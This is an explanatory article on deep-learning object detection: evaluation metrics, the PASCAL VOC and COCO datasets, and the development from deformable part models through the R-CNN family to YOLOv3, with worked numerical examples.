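# R-CNN and YOLO: object detection with deep neural networks

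## What object detection is and how it is scored

Object detection is a computer vision task. Given a picture and a fixed list of object classes, such as person, car and dog, a detector has to find every object of those classes, name its class and draw a box around it. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection*, list robot vision, consumer electronics, autonomous driving and video surveillance among its uses. Two families of neural networks made detection accurate and then fast. Ross Girshick, Jeff Donahue and colleagues introduced the first, R-CNN, in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013). Joseph Redmon and colleagues introduced the second, YOLO, in a paper they released in 2015 and presented at a conference in 2016. Both families took their task, test photographs and scoring rules from earlier work,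 and claims that one detector beats another make little sense without those rules.

A photograph shows a street with two parked cars, one partly hiding the other, a man on a bicycle and a dog on the pavement. Image classification gives the whole photograph one label, perhaps "car", and no positions. Detection produces five boxes, one each for the two cars, the man, the bicycle and the dog. Instance segmentation traces each of the five objects pixel by pixel, so the output shows exactly where the front car covers the rear one. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class without separating objects, so the two cars would appear as a single patch of "car". Liu and colleagues found no universal agreement on what terms like detection, localization and recognition mean.

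A bounding box is an upright rectangle defined by four numbers: the two coordinates of a corner, the width and the height. It is a compromise between close fit and quick labelling. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues point out in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that a box fits a bus or a train well but fits badly around a person with outstretched arms or an aeroplane taking off, where much of the rectangle is background. Outlining an object, however, can easily take ten times as long as boxing it, according to a later retrospective by the same organisers, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*.

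### Overlap and duplicates

A detector's box will almost never match a human-drawn box exactly, so scoring needs a measure of how close the two are. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

If a predicted box and the true box both measure 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 50 pixels sideways, they share 5,000 square pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33. The detection fails at the usual threshold of 0.5, even though the predicted box covers half of the true one. With a shift of 20 pixels, the shared area is 8,000 and the combined area 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. That passes at 0.5 but fails at a stricter threshold of 0.75. A sideways shift of s pixels gives these boxes an IoU of (100 − s)/(100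 + s), so the 0.5 threshold allows a shift of about 33 pixels and the 0.75 threshold about 14.

A third of the object's width is a large error to allow. Everingham and colleagues allowed it deliberately because the boxes drawn by people are also inexact. For example, it is partly a matter of opinion where the box around a person with spread arms and legs should end.

Only one detection per object counts as correct, so five boxes on one car count as one hit and four false alarms. Detectors usually remove duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). In the greedy form that R-CNN uses, the program takes one class at a time, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats with the best box left. NMS does not distinguish a duplicate from a box on a second, overlapping object, so in the street scene it may delete the box on the half-hidden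 car and keep only the one on the car in front.

### Average precision

The detector gives every box a confidence score. For each class, the boxes from the whole test set are ranked by this score. Precision at a given cut-off is the share of boxes above it that are correct. Recall is the share of all real objects of that class that those boxes find. Lowering the cut-off tends to raise recall and reduce precision.

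Plain accuracy would be a poor way to score a detector. A detector that searches an image window by window checks many thousands of windows without the object for every one that contains it, so a program that rejected every window would be right nearly every time.

Average precision (AP) summarizes the ranked list for one class as a single number. Suppose the test images contain two dogs and the detector returns three dog boxes, of which the first and third are correct.

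| Rank | Box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | wrong | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | right | 2/3 | 1 |

The detector finds a new dog at ranks 1 and 3, where precision is 1 and 2/3. AP is the mean of those two values, 0.83. If the detector had never found the second dog, that dog would have contributed a zero and AP would be 0.5. Another wrong box, ranked fourth, would not change AP because the detector has already found both dogs. Missed objects and high-confidence mistakes therefore lower AP, but many low-confidence mistakes may not affect it.

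Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, and papers usually report both as percentages. Every class counts equally, regardless of how many objects it contains. The 2007 edition of the PASCAL VOC dataset contains 9,218 people and 421 dining tables, but a one-point gain in AP on either class raises mAP by the same amount.

### PASCAL VOC and COCO

PASCAL VOC (Visual Object Classes) was an annual competition that ran from 2005 to 2012 and took its name from an EU-funded research network. From 2007 it had 20 classes, covering vehicles, animals, household objects and people. The 2007 dataset holds 9,963 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with 24,640 labelled objects. Annotators labelled them at a single "annotation party" at the University of Leeds, where the organisers could check that everyone followed the same guidelines. By 2012 the training and validation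 sets held 11,540 images with 31,561 objects. The organisers marked some objects as "difficult", for example because they were tiny or badly lit, and left them out of the scoring. From 2008 they also kept the test labels private, because they had seen some evidence that researchers were tuning their systems on the 2007 test set.

VOC changed its formula for AP in 2010. Until then, the organisers sampled precision at eleven levels of recall (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), taking at each level the best precision at that recall or higher. In the dog example, precision is 1 at the six lower levels and 2/3 at the five upper ones, so AP is 0.85. This method proved too crude to separate weak detectors from one another, so the new formula uses every point on the curve, which gives an AP of 0.83 in the same example.

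A group including several Microsoft researchers created COCO (Common Objects in Context). Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) argued in *Microsoft COCO* that existing datasets had too many tidy pictures with one large object in the middle. A search for "dog" returns portraits of dogs, so the group searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", which usually returned photographs cluttered with other things as well. The resulting dataset has 328,000 images with an average of 7.7 labelled objects each, compared with 2.3 in VOC.

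Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, spent more than 70,000 hours on the labels. They first named the classes present in an image, then put a cross on each object, then traced its outline. The bounding box is a tight rectangle around that outline. Lin and colleagues planned 91 classes but collected outlines for only 80. The 11 they dropped include street signs, which were too ambiguous, and shoes, which were too numerous. In dense crowds, workers outlined ten to fifteen people and painted over the rest as one region, which the scoring ignores.

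Counts of the labelled objects in COCO vary. Lin and colleagues give 2.5 million, while *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives 1.5 million objects in 80 classes, and 330,000 images, more than 200,000 of them labelled. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of methods for interpreting detectors, still ranks COCO among the most comprehensive and reputable datasets for detection.

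COCO is much harder than VOC. Lin and colleagues took a detector trained on VOC 2012 and tested it on the same 20 classes in both datasets. It scored 29.6% on VOC and 16.9% on COCO.

COCO's main score, COCO AP, is also stricter about position. It is mAP averaged over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, a choice Redmon later criticised. The score at the 0.5 threshold alone is called AP50. Suppose a detector finds every object and raises no false alarms, but places each box with the 20-pixel error from the earlier example, which gives an IoU of 0.67. It passes at four thresholds (0.5, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65) and fails at the other six, so its AP50 is 100% but its COCO AP is 40%. In a paper on COCO, "AP" alone normally means COCO AP. A detector with 40% on COCO may well be better than one with 60% on VOC.

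### Detection before 2014

Most entries to the 2007 VOC competition used a sliding window. A classifier for one class, such as cars, scores a rectangular patch of the image. The program moves the patch across the whole image, repeats the search at other sizes, and keeps the patches that score well. It then uses non-maximum suppression (NMS) to keep only the highest-scoring patch in each group of overlapping ones.

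Raw pixels are a bad input for such a classifier, because the same car has different pixel values in sun and in shade. Researchers therefore designed features by hand. The most influential for detection was the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs used in 2005 to find pedestrians. A gradient is the direction and strength of the change in brightness at a pixel. HOG divides the image into small cells, typically 8 by 8 pixels, and tallies the gradient directions in each. The result is a rough map of edges that changes little with lighting or small deformations of the object. The only learned part was a template of weights, which an algorithm fitted to give high scores to the maps of cars and low scores to those of everything else.

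One stiff template copes badly with things that bend or come in many shapes. The deformable part model (DPM) loosened it. As Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, explain, the model has a coarse "root" template for the whole object and finer templates, eight in their experiments, for its parts. In a model of a face the root might cover the head and the parts the eyes, nose and mouth. A kind of spring ties each part to its ideal place relative to the root, and the cost of moving it is a quadratic function of the displacement:

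score = match of the root + matches of the parts − cost of stretching the springs + a constant

For each position of the root, the program finds the best place for every part, then adds up the score. Each class has several such models, so side and front views of a bicycle can have different templates. Training requires only boxes around whole objects, because the algorithm estimates where the parts are, fits the templates to that estimate, then estimates the part positions again.

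*A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model*, by Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan, describes the first version of DPM, which doubled the best AP from the 2006 person-detection contest and beat the best 2007 results in ten of the twenty VOC classes. After they released their code, DPM became the reference method until the competition ended. Its scores were still low. *Discriminatively Trained Deformable Part Models* (2010), the page by Felzenszwalb, Girshick and McAllester for the fourth release of the code, reports a mean AP of 32.3% on VOC 2007, or 34.1% when the program also used context from the rest of the image. Without context, bicycles reached 59.5% and cars 57.9%, but dogs only 11.1% and birds 10.0%. The springs seem to have helped with moderate changes of shape, but much less with large ones, such as when an animal curls up.

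Progress then slowed. Girshick and colleagues describe 2010 to 2012 as years of small gains from combining many systems and making minor changes to methods that already worked. The VOC organisers' retrospective is slightly more positive, reporting a gradual rise in the best score for most classes. The winning entry of 2012, from the University of Amsterdam, averaged 40.9% over the twenty classes, compared with 33.4% for DPM on the 2010 test. This gap is not large, and it is only a rough guide because the test sets differ. The Amsterdam team replaced the sliding window with a program that split the image into segments and used them to propose candidate boxes, which left time for features that took more computation on each candidate.

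### Convolutional networks and the 2012 ImageNet result

A convolutional network (CNN) learns its features as well as its classifier. The first layer slides many small filters, each a grid of weights, across the image. At every position, it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the products. Each filter's sums form a new grid called a feature map. The next layer does the same to the first layer's maps, and so on, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Training starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples. Researchers used CNNs heavily in the 1990s, then largely abandoned them for support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier that worked well with hand-designed features.

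In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a large CNN on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection and achieved record accuracy in its annual classification challenge. Participants at that year's challenge workshop argued vigorously over what the result meant. Girshick and colleagues say the main question was how far it would carry over to detection on PASCAL VOC.

It was reasonable to doubt that a network trained to classify images could also locate objects. Krizhevsky's network learned from labels that name what a photograph contains but give no positions, and a network can do well on them by answering "dog" wherever the dog is in the frame. Depth also reduces spatial precision. In the top convolutional layer of the network that Girshick and colleagues used, each unit covers a patch of 195 by 195 pixels, and neighbouring units are 32 pixels apart. If windows are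 placed on a 32-pixel grid, the nearest one can be off by 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Even if the window is exactly the right size, that offset gives an IoU of 0.55 for a 100-pixel object and 0.30 for a 50-pixel object, which is too low to count as a detection. Earlier CNN detectors for faces and pedestrians typically used only two convolutional layers to preserve spatial precision.

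Another option was to train a network to output box coordinates directly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues tried this in 2013 but reached only 30.5% on VOC 2007, below the DPM release from three years earlier. Large CNNs also need a great many training examples, and VOC had boxes for only tens of thousands of objects. R-CNN overcame these obstacles and scored 53.7% on VOC 2010, twenty points above DPM.

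## Detection by region proposals: from R-CNN to Mask R-CNN

R-CNN, short for "regions with CNN features", avoids the localization problem by splitting detection into two stages. A separate program first suggests boxes, called region proposals, that may contain an object of any class. The CNN then only has to classify the contents of each box, which is close to the task it learned on ImageNet. Detectors that work this way are called two-stage detectors. R-CNN was accurate but took many seconds per image. Girshick wrote or co-wrote three successors, Fast R-CNN, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, and each fixed a fault in the one before it.

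### R-CNN

R-CNN gets its proposals from selective search, a program with no neural network, which Uijlings, van de Sande and colleagues (2013) describe in *Selective Search for Object Recognition*. The program cuts the image into small patches, merges the two neighbouring regions that are most alike, and repeats this until the whole image is one region. The box around each region that appears along the way becomes a proposal, so the proposals come in all sizes. Likeness combines colour, texture, size and how well the regions fit together. No single cue is enough. Colour can separate two cats with the same fur texture, but a chameleon on a leaf of its own colour differs only in texture. The program therefore runs eight times with different settings and pools the boxes. On VOC 2007 it produced about 2,100 boxes per image, which covered 98% of the objects at an IoU of 0.5. DPM's sliding window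 covered 93% with about 100,000 boxes per class.

The CNN that Girshick and colleagues used ends in fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, so it accepts only images of one size. R-CNN therefore takes each proposal with a thin border of its surroundings and warps this crop to 227 by 227 pixels, whatever its shape. The network turns the crop into a vector of 4,096 numbers. For each class, a linear support vector machine (SVM) computes a score as a learned weighted sum of these numbers, and NMS removes duplicate detections.

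R-CNN's most common error was placing boxes badly. To reduce these errors, Girshick and colleagues added box regression, in which a linear model for each class uses the network's features to predict how far to move a proposal and how much to resize it.

R-CNN scored 53.7% on VOC 2010. An earlier system by Uijlings and colleagues, which scored 35.1%, is a more informative comparison than DPM because it classified the same selective search boxes, using hand-designed features with 360,000 numbers for each box. R-CNN scored 50.2% even without box regression, so about 15 points of its lead came from better classification of the same proposals.

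The other obstacle was the shortage of labelled boxes. VOC 2007 has about 5,000 training photographs, while the network has roughly 58 million weights. Girshick and colleagues first trained the network to classify ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned it on VOC. They replaced the 1,000-class output layer with one for the 20 VOC classes plus "background" and continued training on warped proposals, using a tenth of the original learning rate to preserve what the network had already learned. Any proposal whose IoU with a true box was at least 0.5 counted as an example of that object, which gave them about 30 times as many positive examples as the true boxes alone.

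Fine-tuning raised mAP on VOC 2007 from 46.2% to 54.2%, and box regression raised it to 58.5%. Even before fine-tuning, with features learned only from ImageNet and only the SVMs trained on VOC, R-CNN was 12 points ahead of DPM. Features from the last convolutional layer, which needs just 6% of the network's weights, scored 44.2%. Fine-tuning added only 3 points to that layer's score but almost 10 to the top layer's. This suggests that the convolutional filters were already useful for detection, and that fine-tuning on the scarce VOC labels mostly trained the upper layers to combine them. Without a network trained on VOC alone, the comparison does not measure the full effect of pre-training. Leaked test images are unlikely to explain the gain, because Girshick and colleagues found near-duplicates in ImageNet for only 38 of the 4,952 test photographs.

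### Fast R-CNN

R-CNN runs its network about 2,000 times per image on crops that overlap heavily, so it repeats much of the same computation. Switching to VGG16, a 16-layer network by Simonyan and Zisserman, raised mAP on VOC 2007 from 58.5% to 66.0% but made each run of the network about seven times slower.

*OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013), a rival system, avoided much of R-CNN's repeated computation by running the convolutional layers once over the whole image and sliding only the final layers across the resulting feature map. Neighbouring windows could then share most of their computation. The windows were initially 36 pixels apart, which was too coarse for good alignment, so Sermanet and colleagues repeated the last pooling step at every offset to cut the spacing to 12 pixels. A second output predicted a box for each window. OverFeat took about 2 seconds per image, roughly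 nine times faster than R-CNN by Girshick and colleagues' estimate, but it scored 24.3% on ImageNet's 200-class detection test, against 31.4% for R-CNN.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition*, combined the single pass with selective search. Their system, SPPnet, finds the part of the feature map under each proposal, divides it into grids of 1, 4, 9 and 36 cells, and keeps the largest value of each feature in each cell. Proposals of any size therefore yield lists of the same length and need no warping. SPPnet computed features 24 to 102 times faster than R-CNN with about the same accuracy. Its weakness was that He and colleagues fine-tuned only the fully connected layers and left the convolutional layers with the weights learned on ImageNet.

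*Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) kept the single pass and made the whole network trainable. It simplified the pooling to one grid, typically 7 by 7, and called this RoI pooling. An RoI (region of interest) is the patch of the feature map under a proposal. If the patch is 21 cells wide and 14 high, each grid cell takes the largest value from a block 3 cells wide and 2 high.

SPPnet's training method drew each example in a batch from a different image, so updating the convolutional layers would have meant processing nearly a full image for every example. Girshick instead took 64 proposals from each of two images, and proposals from the same image shared computation. This is about 64 times faster than taking one proposal from each of 128 images. The similarity between proposals from the same image did not slow learning in practice. When he froze the convolutional layers of VGG16 to imitate SPPnet,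 mAP fell from 66.9% to 61.4%.

Fast R-CNN also merged R-CNN's separate training stages, which fine-tuned the network, fitted the SVMs and then fitted the box regressors. The network now has two outputs for each proposal: a probability for every class, including background, and four box corrections for every object class. A single loss, the quantity that training reduces, covers both:

loss = −log p(u) + λ × [u ≥ 1] × (sum over the four corrections of smooth(t − v))

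Here u is the number of the true class, with 0 for background, and p(u) is the probability the network gives it. The bracket equals 1 for objects and 0 for background, which has no true box to aim at. Each t is a predicted correction and v is the right value. The constant λ sets the balance between the two parts, and Girshick used 1 throughout. The function "smooth", known as smooth L1, is

smooth(d) = 0.5d² if |d| < 1, and |d| − 0.5 otherwise

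The smooth L1 loss is 0.125 for an error of 0.5 and 3.5 for an error of 4, compared with 8 for half the squared error in the second case. Training changes the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss. The slope of a squared error keeps growing with the error, so a few wildly wrong boxes can destabilize training. Smooth L1 reduces this risk because its slope never exceeds 1.

Training the two outputs together gave 66.9% on VOC 2007, compared with 64.0% when Girshick trained the classifier first and added the box regressor afterwards. The SVMs turned out to be unnecessary, since putting them back gave 66.8%. His timings for the three systems, all with VGG16, show how much the redesign saved:

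| System | Training time | Time per image, without proposals | VOC 2007 mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-CNN | 84 hours | 47 s | 66.0% |
| SPPnet | 25 hours | 2.3 s | 63.1% |
| Fast R-CNN | 9.5 hours | 0.32 s | 66.9% |

The gain in accuracy over R-CNN is small. The main achievement is that Fast R-CNN reached the same level about 150 times faster.

### Faster R-CNN

The times in the table exclude selective search, which takes about 1.5 seconds per image and had become by far the slowest part of detection. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) replaced it with a region proposal network (RPN), a few extra layers that work on the feature map the detector already computes.

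The RPN slides a 3-by-3 window over the feature map. At each position it considers nine anchors, which are fixed reference boxes centred on that position, one for each combination of three areas (128², 256² and 512² pixels) and three shapes (square, twice as wide as high, and twice as high as wide). For each anchor, the RPN outputs a score for whether it contains an object of any class and four corrections that turn the anchor into a better-fitting box. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has about 60 by 40 positions, and so around 20,000 anchors.

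Each anchor needs a label for training. An anchor is positive if its IoU with any true box is above 0.7, or if it has the highest IoU with some true box. The second condition covers the rare objects that no anchor fits well. Any other anchor is negative if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3. Training ignores the remaining anchors.

Suppose a dog's true box is 160 pixels wide and 112 high, with its centre at (320, 200), and consider the anchors centred at (304, 208). The 128-by-128 anchor has an IoU of 0.72 with the dog's box, so it is positive. The wide anchor of the same area reaches 0.69 and plays no part in training. The 256-by-256 anchor contains the whole dog, but also so much background that its IoU is 0.27, which makes it negative. For the positive anchor, the RPN should learn to output these four corrections, where x, y, w and h are the centre, width and height of the true box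 and the subscript a marks those of the anchor:

| Correction | Formula | Value for the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal shift | (x − xₐ)/wₐ | (320 − 304)/128 = 0.125 |
| Vertical shift | (y − yₐ)/hₐ | (200 − 208)/128 = −0.0625 |
| Width | log(w/wₐ) | log(160/128) = 0.223 |
| Height | log(h/hₐ) | log(112/128) = −0.134 |

R-CNN and Fast R-CNN use the same formulas, with a proposal in place of the anchor. Because the formulas divide by the anchor's size, a dog twice as large in an anchor twice as large needs the same corrections. The logarithm makes the corrections for doubling and halving equal in size and opposite in sign, and it guarantees that the predicted width is positive. At test time the program inverts the formulas, which gives a new centre of 304 + 0.125 × 128 = 320 and a new width of 128 × e^0.223 = 160.

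The RPN's loss has the same form as Fast R-CNN's, with only two classes, object and background. After NMS, the 300 highest-scoring boxes go to a Fast R-CNN detector, which classifies them and corrects them again. Ren and colleagues trained the two parts in turn until both worked with the same convolutional layers. Their timings with VGG16 were:

| Step | Selective search + Fast R-CNN | Faster R-CNN |
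|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 146 ms | 141 ms |
| Proposals | 1,510 ms | 10 ms |
| Classifying the proposals | 174 ms | 47 ms |
| Total | 1,830 ms | 198 ms |

The comparison somewhat favors the RPN because, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, it ran on a GPU while selective search ran on a CPU. Even EdgeBoxes, a faster proposal program than selective search, took 0.2 seconds per image, which is as long as Faster R-CNN takes for the entire detection process.

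Faster R-CNN was also more accurate than Fast R-CNN with selective search. Trained on images from both VOC 2007 and VOC 2012, it scored 73.2% on the 2007 test, against 70.0% for Fast R-CNN. Trained on the 2007 images alone, it scored 69.9%. Girshick had reported 66.9% for Fast R-CNN in that setting, but Ren and colleagues got 68.1% with their own code, so part of the apparent gain came from the implementation.

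To find out what the two RPN outputs contribute, Ren and colleagues took a fixed detector with a smaller network and changed only its proposals. With the RPN's best 300 boxes, its mAP was 56.8%. With uncorrected anchors it fell to 52.1%, so the nine fixed shapes are not accurate enough on their own. Without the scores, they had to pick boxes at random. This made little difference with 1,000 boxes (55.8% against 56.3%), but with 100 boxes mAP fell from 55.1% to 44.6%. The scores therefore let the detector work with few proposals, which also saves time. Square anchors in three sizes did almost as well as all nine anchors (69.8% against 69.9%, with VGG16), but using a single anchor per position lowered mAP by 3 to 4 points.

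Ren and colleagues also tried removing the proposal stage. They had Fast R-CNN classify about 20,000 regularly spaced boxes directly, imitating OverFeat, and mAP fell from 58.7% to 53.9%. This was evidence for using two stages, but they tested only one single-stage design, and it used a detector built for proposals.

Faster R-CNN with VGG16 reached a COCO AP of 21.9%. The RPN learns to propose regions from the same features the detector uses, so a better backbone (the part of the network that produces the feature maps) improves both. Replacing VGG16 with the 101-layer ResNet-101 raised COCO AP on the validation images from 21.2% to 27.2%. A system built on Faster R-CNN, with further additions and several networks combined, reached 37.4% and won the COCO 2015 detection competition. It also won that year's ImageNet detection contest by 8.5 points.

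### Mask R-CNN

Faster R-CNN locates objects only with boxes, and its RoI pooling is too imprecise for anything finer. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) extended it to instance segmentation by adding a third output that marks which pixels in the box belong to the object.

This mask branch is a small convolutional network that produces a grid, 28 by 28 in one version, for each class. Every cell holds the probability that the object covers that spot. The loss becomes the sum of three parts, for class, box and mask. The mask part is the average over the cells of the log loss for "object" or "not object", and it counts only the grid for the true class. In use, the class output decides which grid to keep, and the program enlarges it to the size of the box. The classes therefore do not compete for pixels. When He and colleagues made them compete, as was usual in semantic segmentation,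 mask AP on COCO fell from 30.3% to 24.8%. (Mask AP is COCO AP with IoU measured between outlines instead of boxes.)

The imprecision in RoI pooling comes from rounding. At stride 16, the feature map has one cell for every 16 pixels of the image. A box edge at pixel 100 falls at 100/16 = 6.25 on the map. RoI pooling rounds this to 6, which corresponds to pixel 96, so the features come from a region that starts 4 pixels too far left. The error can be as large as 8 pixels, and RoI pooling rounds again when it divides the region into a grid. A classifier can still recognize an object from slightly shifted features, but a mask predicted from them will be in the wrong place.

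RoIAlign, the replacement, does not round. It keeps the edge at 6.25, picks four points inside each grid cell and estimates the features at each point from the nearest map cells, giving closer cells more weight. Along one axis, the value at 6.25 is three quarters of the value at 6 plus one quarter of the value at 7. He and colleagues compared the two methods on COCO with a 50-layer backbone:

| Stride | Method | Mask AP | Mask AP at IoU 0.75 |
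|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | RoI pooling | 26.9% | 26.4% |
| 16 | RoIAlign | 30.3% | 31.5% |
| 32 | RoI pooling | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| 32 | RoIAlign | 30.9% | 32.1% |

The gains are largest at the coarser stride and the stricter threshold, where rounding reduces accuracy most. He and colleagues also tested an earlier method, RoIWarp, which averages neighbouring cells in a similar way but still rounds the box. It scored 27.2% at stride 16, hardly better than RoI pooling, so the improvement comes from removing the rounding, not from the averaging. Box AP also rose at stride 32, from 28.2% to 34.0%.

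The main version of Mask R-CNN uses ResNet-101 with a feature pyramid network, which supplies feature maps at several resolutions so that the network can detect small objects on the finer ones. It reached a mask AP of 35.7% on COCO. The winner of the 2016 segmentation contest reached 33.6% with its best single model, using extra techniques, such as testing each image at several sizes, that Mask R-CNN did not use. All three winning teams in COCO's 2017 instance segmentation contest built on Mask R-CNN.

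Mask R-CNN also detected boxes more accurately than Faster R-CNN. With the same backbone, Faster R-CNN had a box AP of 36.2%. RoIAlign raised this to 37.3%, and training with the mask branch raised it to 38.2%, even though the test used only the boxes. Learning to predict masks apparently helped the network predict boxes. Mask R-CNN took 195 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, or about five images a second, roughly the same speed as Faster R-CNN with VGG16 two years earlier.

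## Detection in a single pass: YOLO and its successors

Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN were too slow for live video. In *You Only Look Once* (2015), Redmon, Divvala and colleagues reached video speed by dropping region proposals. Their detector, YOLO, is single-stage because one network takes the whole image and outputs all the boxes and classes at once. Girshick, who had started the R-CNN line, was a co-author.

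### The first YOLO

YOLO resizes every image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each 64 pixels wide. The cell that contains an object's centre has to detect that object. An object centred at (200, 310) belongs to the cell in column 3, row 4, counting from 0, because 200/64 = 3.125 and 310/64 ≈ 4.84.

Each cell predicts two boxes, each with five numbers. Two give the centre as a position within the cell, and two give the width and height as fractions of the image. If the object in the example is 112 pixels wide and 224 high, the correct values for these four numbers are 0.125, 0.84, 0.25 and 0.5. The fifth number is a confidence, which should equal the IoU between the predicted box and the true one, or 0 if the cell contains no object. The cell also predicts a probability for each of the 20 VOC classes, and its two boxes share these probabilities. Each cell therefore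 outputs 2 × 5 + 20 = 30 numbers, and the full 7 × 7 × 30 output describes 98 boxes.

A box's score for a class is the cell's probability for that class times the box's confidence. If the cell's probability for "dog" is 0.8 and the box's confidence is 0.6, the score is 0.48. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates, but it adds only 2 to 3 points of mean average precision (mAP), because the grid already limits how many boxes are predicted for one object.

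During training, only one of a cell's two boxes is "responsible" for an object: the one that currently has the higher IoU with the true box. As a result, the two predictors gradually specialize in different sizes and shapes. The loss is a sum of squared errors with five terms, where a hat marks the other value in each comparison of prediction and truth:

| Error | Term | Weight | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
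| Centre | (x − x̂)² + (y − ŷ)² | 5 | responsible boxes |
| Size | (√w − √ŵ)² + (√h − √ĥ)² | 5 | responsible boxes |
| Confidence, object | (C − Ĉ)² | 1 | responsible boxes |
| Confidence, no object | (C − Ĉ)² | 0.5 | all other boxes |
| Class | sum over classes of (p − p̂)² | 1 | cells with an object |

The weights compensate for the large number of boxes with no object to detect. In an image with one object, 97 of the 98 boxes should have a confidence of 0. With equal weights, the gradients from these boxes can overpower the gradient from the remaining box, and training may diverge early on.

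The square roots make the loss penalize the same error more in a small box than in a large one. Suppose YOLO predicts a width of 60 pixels for an object 40 pixels wide, and 380 for one 360 pixels wide. If everything else is right, the IoU is 0.67 for the small object and 0.95 for the large one, but a plain squared error would penalize the two equally. With square roots, the penalty for the small box is about seven times the penalty for the large one. Redmon and colleagues describe the square roots as only a partial fix.

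### How YOLO compared with the R-CNN family

Redmon and colleagues set the bar for real time at 30 images a second. They compared these detectors on VOC 2007, after training them on images from both VOC 2007 and VOC 2012:

| Detector | mAP | Images a second |
|---|---|---|
| Fast YOLO (9 convolutional layers) | 52.7% | 155 |
| YOLO (24 convolutional layers) | 63.4% | 45 |
| YOLO with VGG16 | 66.4% | 21 |
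| Faster R-CNN with a smaller network | 62.1% | 18 |
| Faster R-CNN with VGG16 | 73.2% | 7 |
| Fast R-CNN | 70.0% | 0.5 |

The two VGG16 rows give the fairest comparison of the designs because they share a backbone. Dropping the proposal stage tripled the speed and lowered mAP by about 7 points. The best earlier real-time detector, a version of DPM that ran at 30 images a second, scored only 26.1%, although it was trained on the 2007 images alone.

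YOLO and Fast R-CNN also made different mistakes. For each class, Redmon and colleagues took as many top-ranked boxes as there were real objects and sorted the wrong ones by type of error. More than half of YOLO's errors were boxes of the right class in roughly the right place, with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. Fast R-CNN placed its boxes more accurately, but 13.6% of its top detections were on background, almost three times YOLO's share. Redmon and colleagues attribute YOLO's lower share to context, since it predicts every box from the whole image. They did not test that explanation separately, and YOLO may also have made fewer background errors because it scores 98 boxes per image, while Fast R-CNN scores about 2,000.

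YOLO and Fast R-CNN make different errors, so they work well together. Redmon and colleagues raised the score of a Fast R-CNN box whenever YOLO had predicted a similar one, which lifted the best Fast R-CNN model from 71.8% to 75.0%. Combining that model with other versions of Fast R-CNN added at most 0.6 points, so the gain did not come simply from using two networks. The combination with YOLO is as slow as Fast R-CNN alone.

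YOLO was also more accurate than R-CNN on paintings. With both trained on photographs, YOLO's average precision for detecting people fell from 59.2% on VOC 2007 to 53.3% on Picasso's work, while R-CNN's fell from 54.2% to 10.4%. Redmon and colleagues attribute R-CNN's drop to selective search, which suits natural images. The result is therefore weaker evidence against Faster R-CNN, which learns its proposals and was not tested.

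The grid causes YOLO's worst failures. Each cell predicts two boxes and only one set of class probabilities, so if a dog and a ball have their centres in the same cell, YOLO cannot label both correctly. In a flock of birds, a cell can contain more centres than it has boxes. Small objects are difficult even when they stand alone, because the features are coarse. On VOC 2012, YOLO's AP for bottles was 22.7%, against 38.7% for Fast R-CNN.

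### YOLOv2 and YOLOv3

In YOLOv2, released in 2016, Redmon and Ali Farhadi adopted anchor boxes from Faster R-CNN. They grouped the boxes in the training data into clusters and used the typical box of each cluster as an anchor, rather than choosing the anchors' shapes by hand. They also added batch normalization, which makes training more stable by rescaling the outputs inside the network to a similar range.

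Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, kept these anchors. The network predicts four numbers for each one, and the program converts them into a box:

centre x = σ(tₓ) + cₓ, width = p × e^t

Here cₓ is the column of the cell, p is the anchor's width and t is the predicted width correction. The vertical formulas have the same form. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the centre always stays inside its cell. Faster R-CNN's formula doesn't limit the centre this way, and training was less stable when Redmon and Farhadi tried it.

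The main change in YOLOv3 was prediction at three scales. After predicting on the coarsest grid, the network enlarges its feature map, joins it to a finer map from an earlier layer and predicts again, then repeats this once more. For an image of 608 by 608 pixels, the grids have 19, 38 and 76 cells per side. With three anchors per cell, that makes 22,743 boxes, compared with 98 in the first YOLO. Each box has its own class scores. For small objects, COCO AP rose from 5.0% in YOLOv2 to 18.3% in YOLOv3.

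The new backbone, Darknet-53, has 53 convolutional layers, with shortcut connections that carry data past some of them. It classified ImageNet photographs about as accurately as ResNet-152 (77.2% against 77.6%) at twice the speed.

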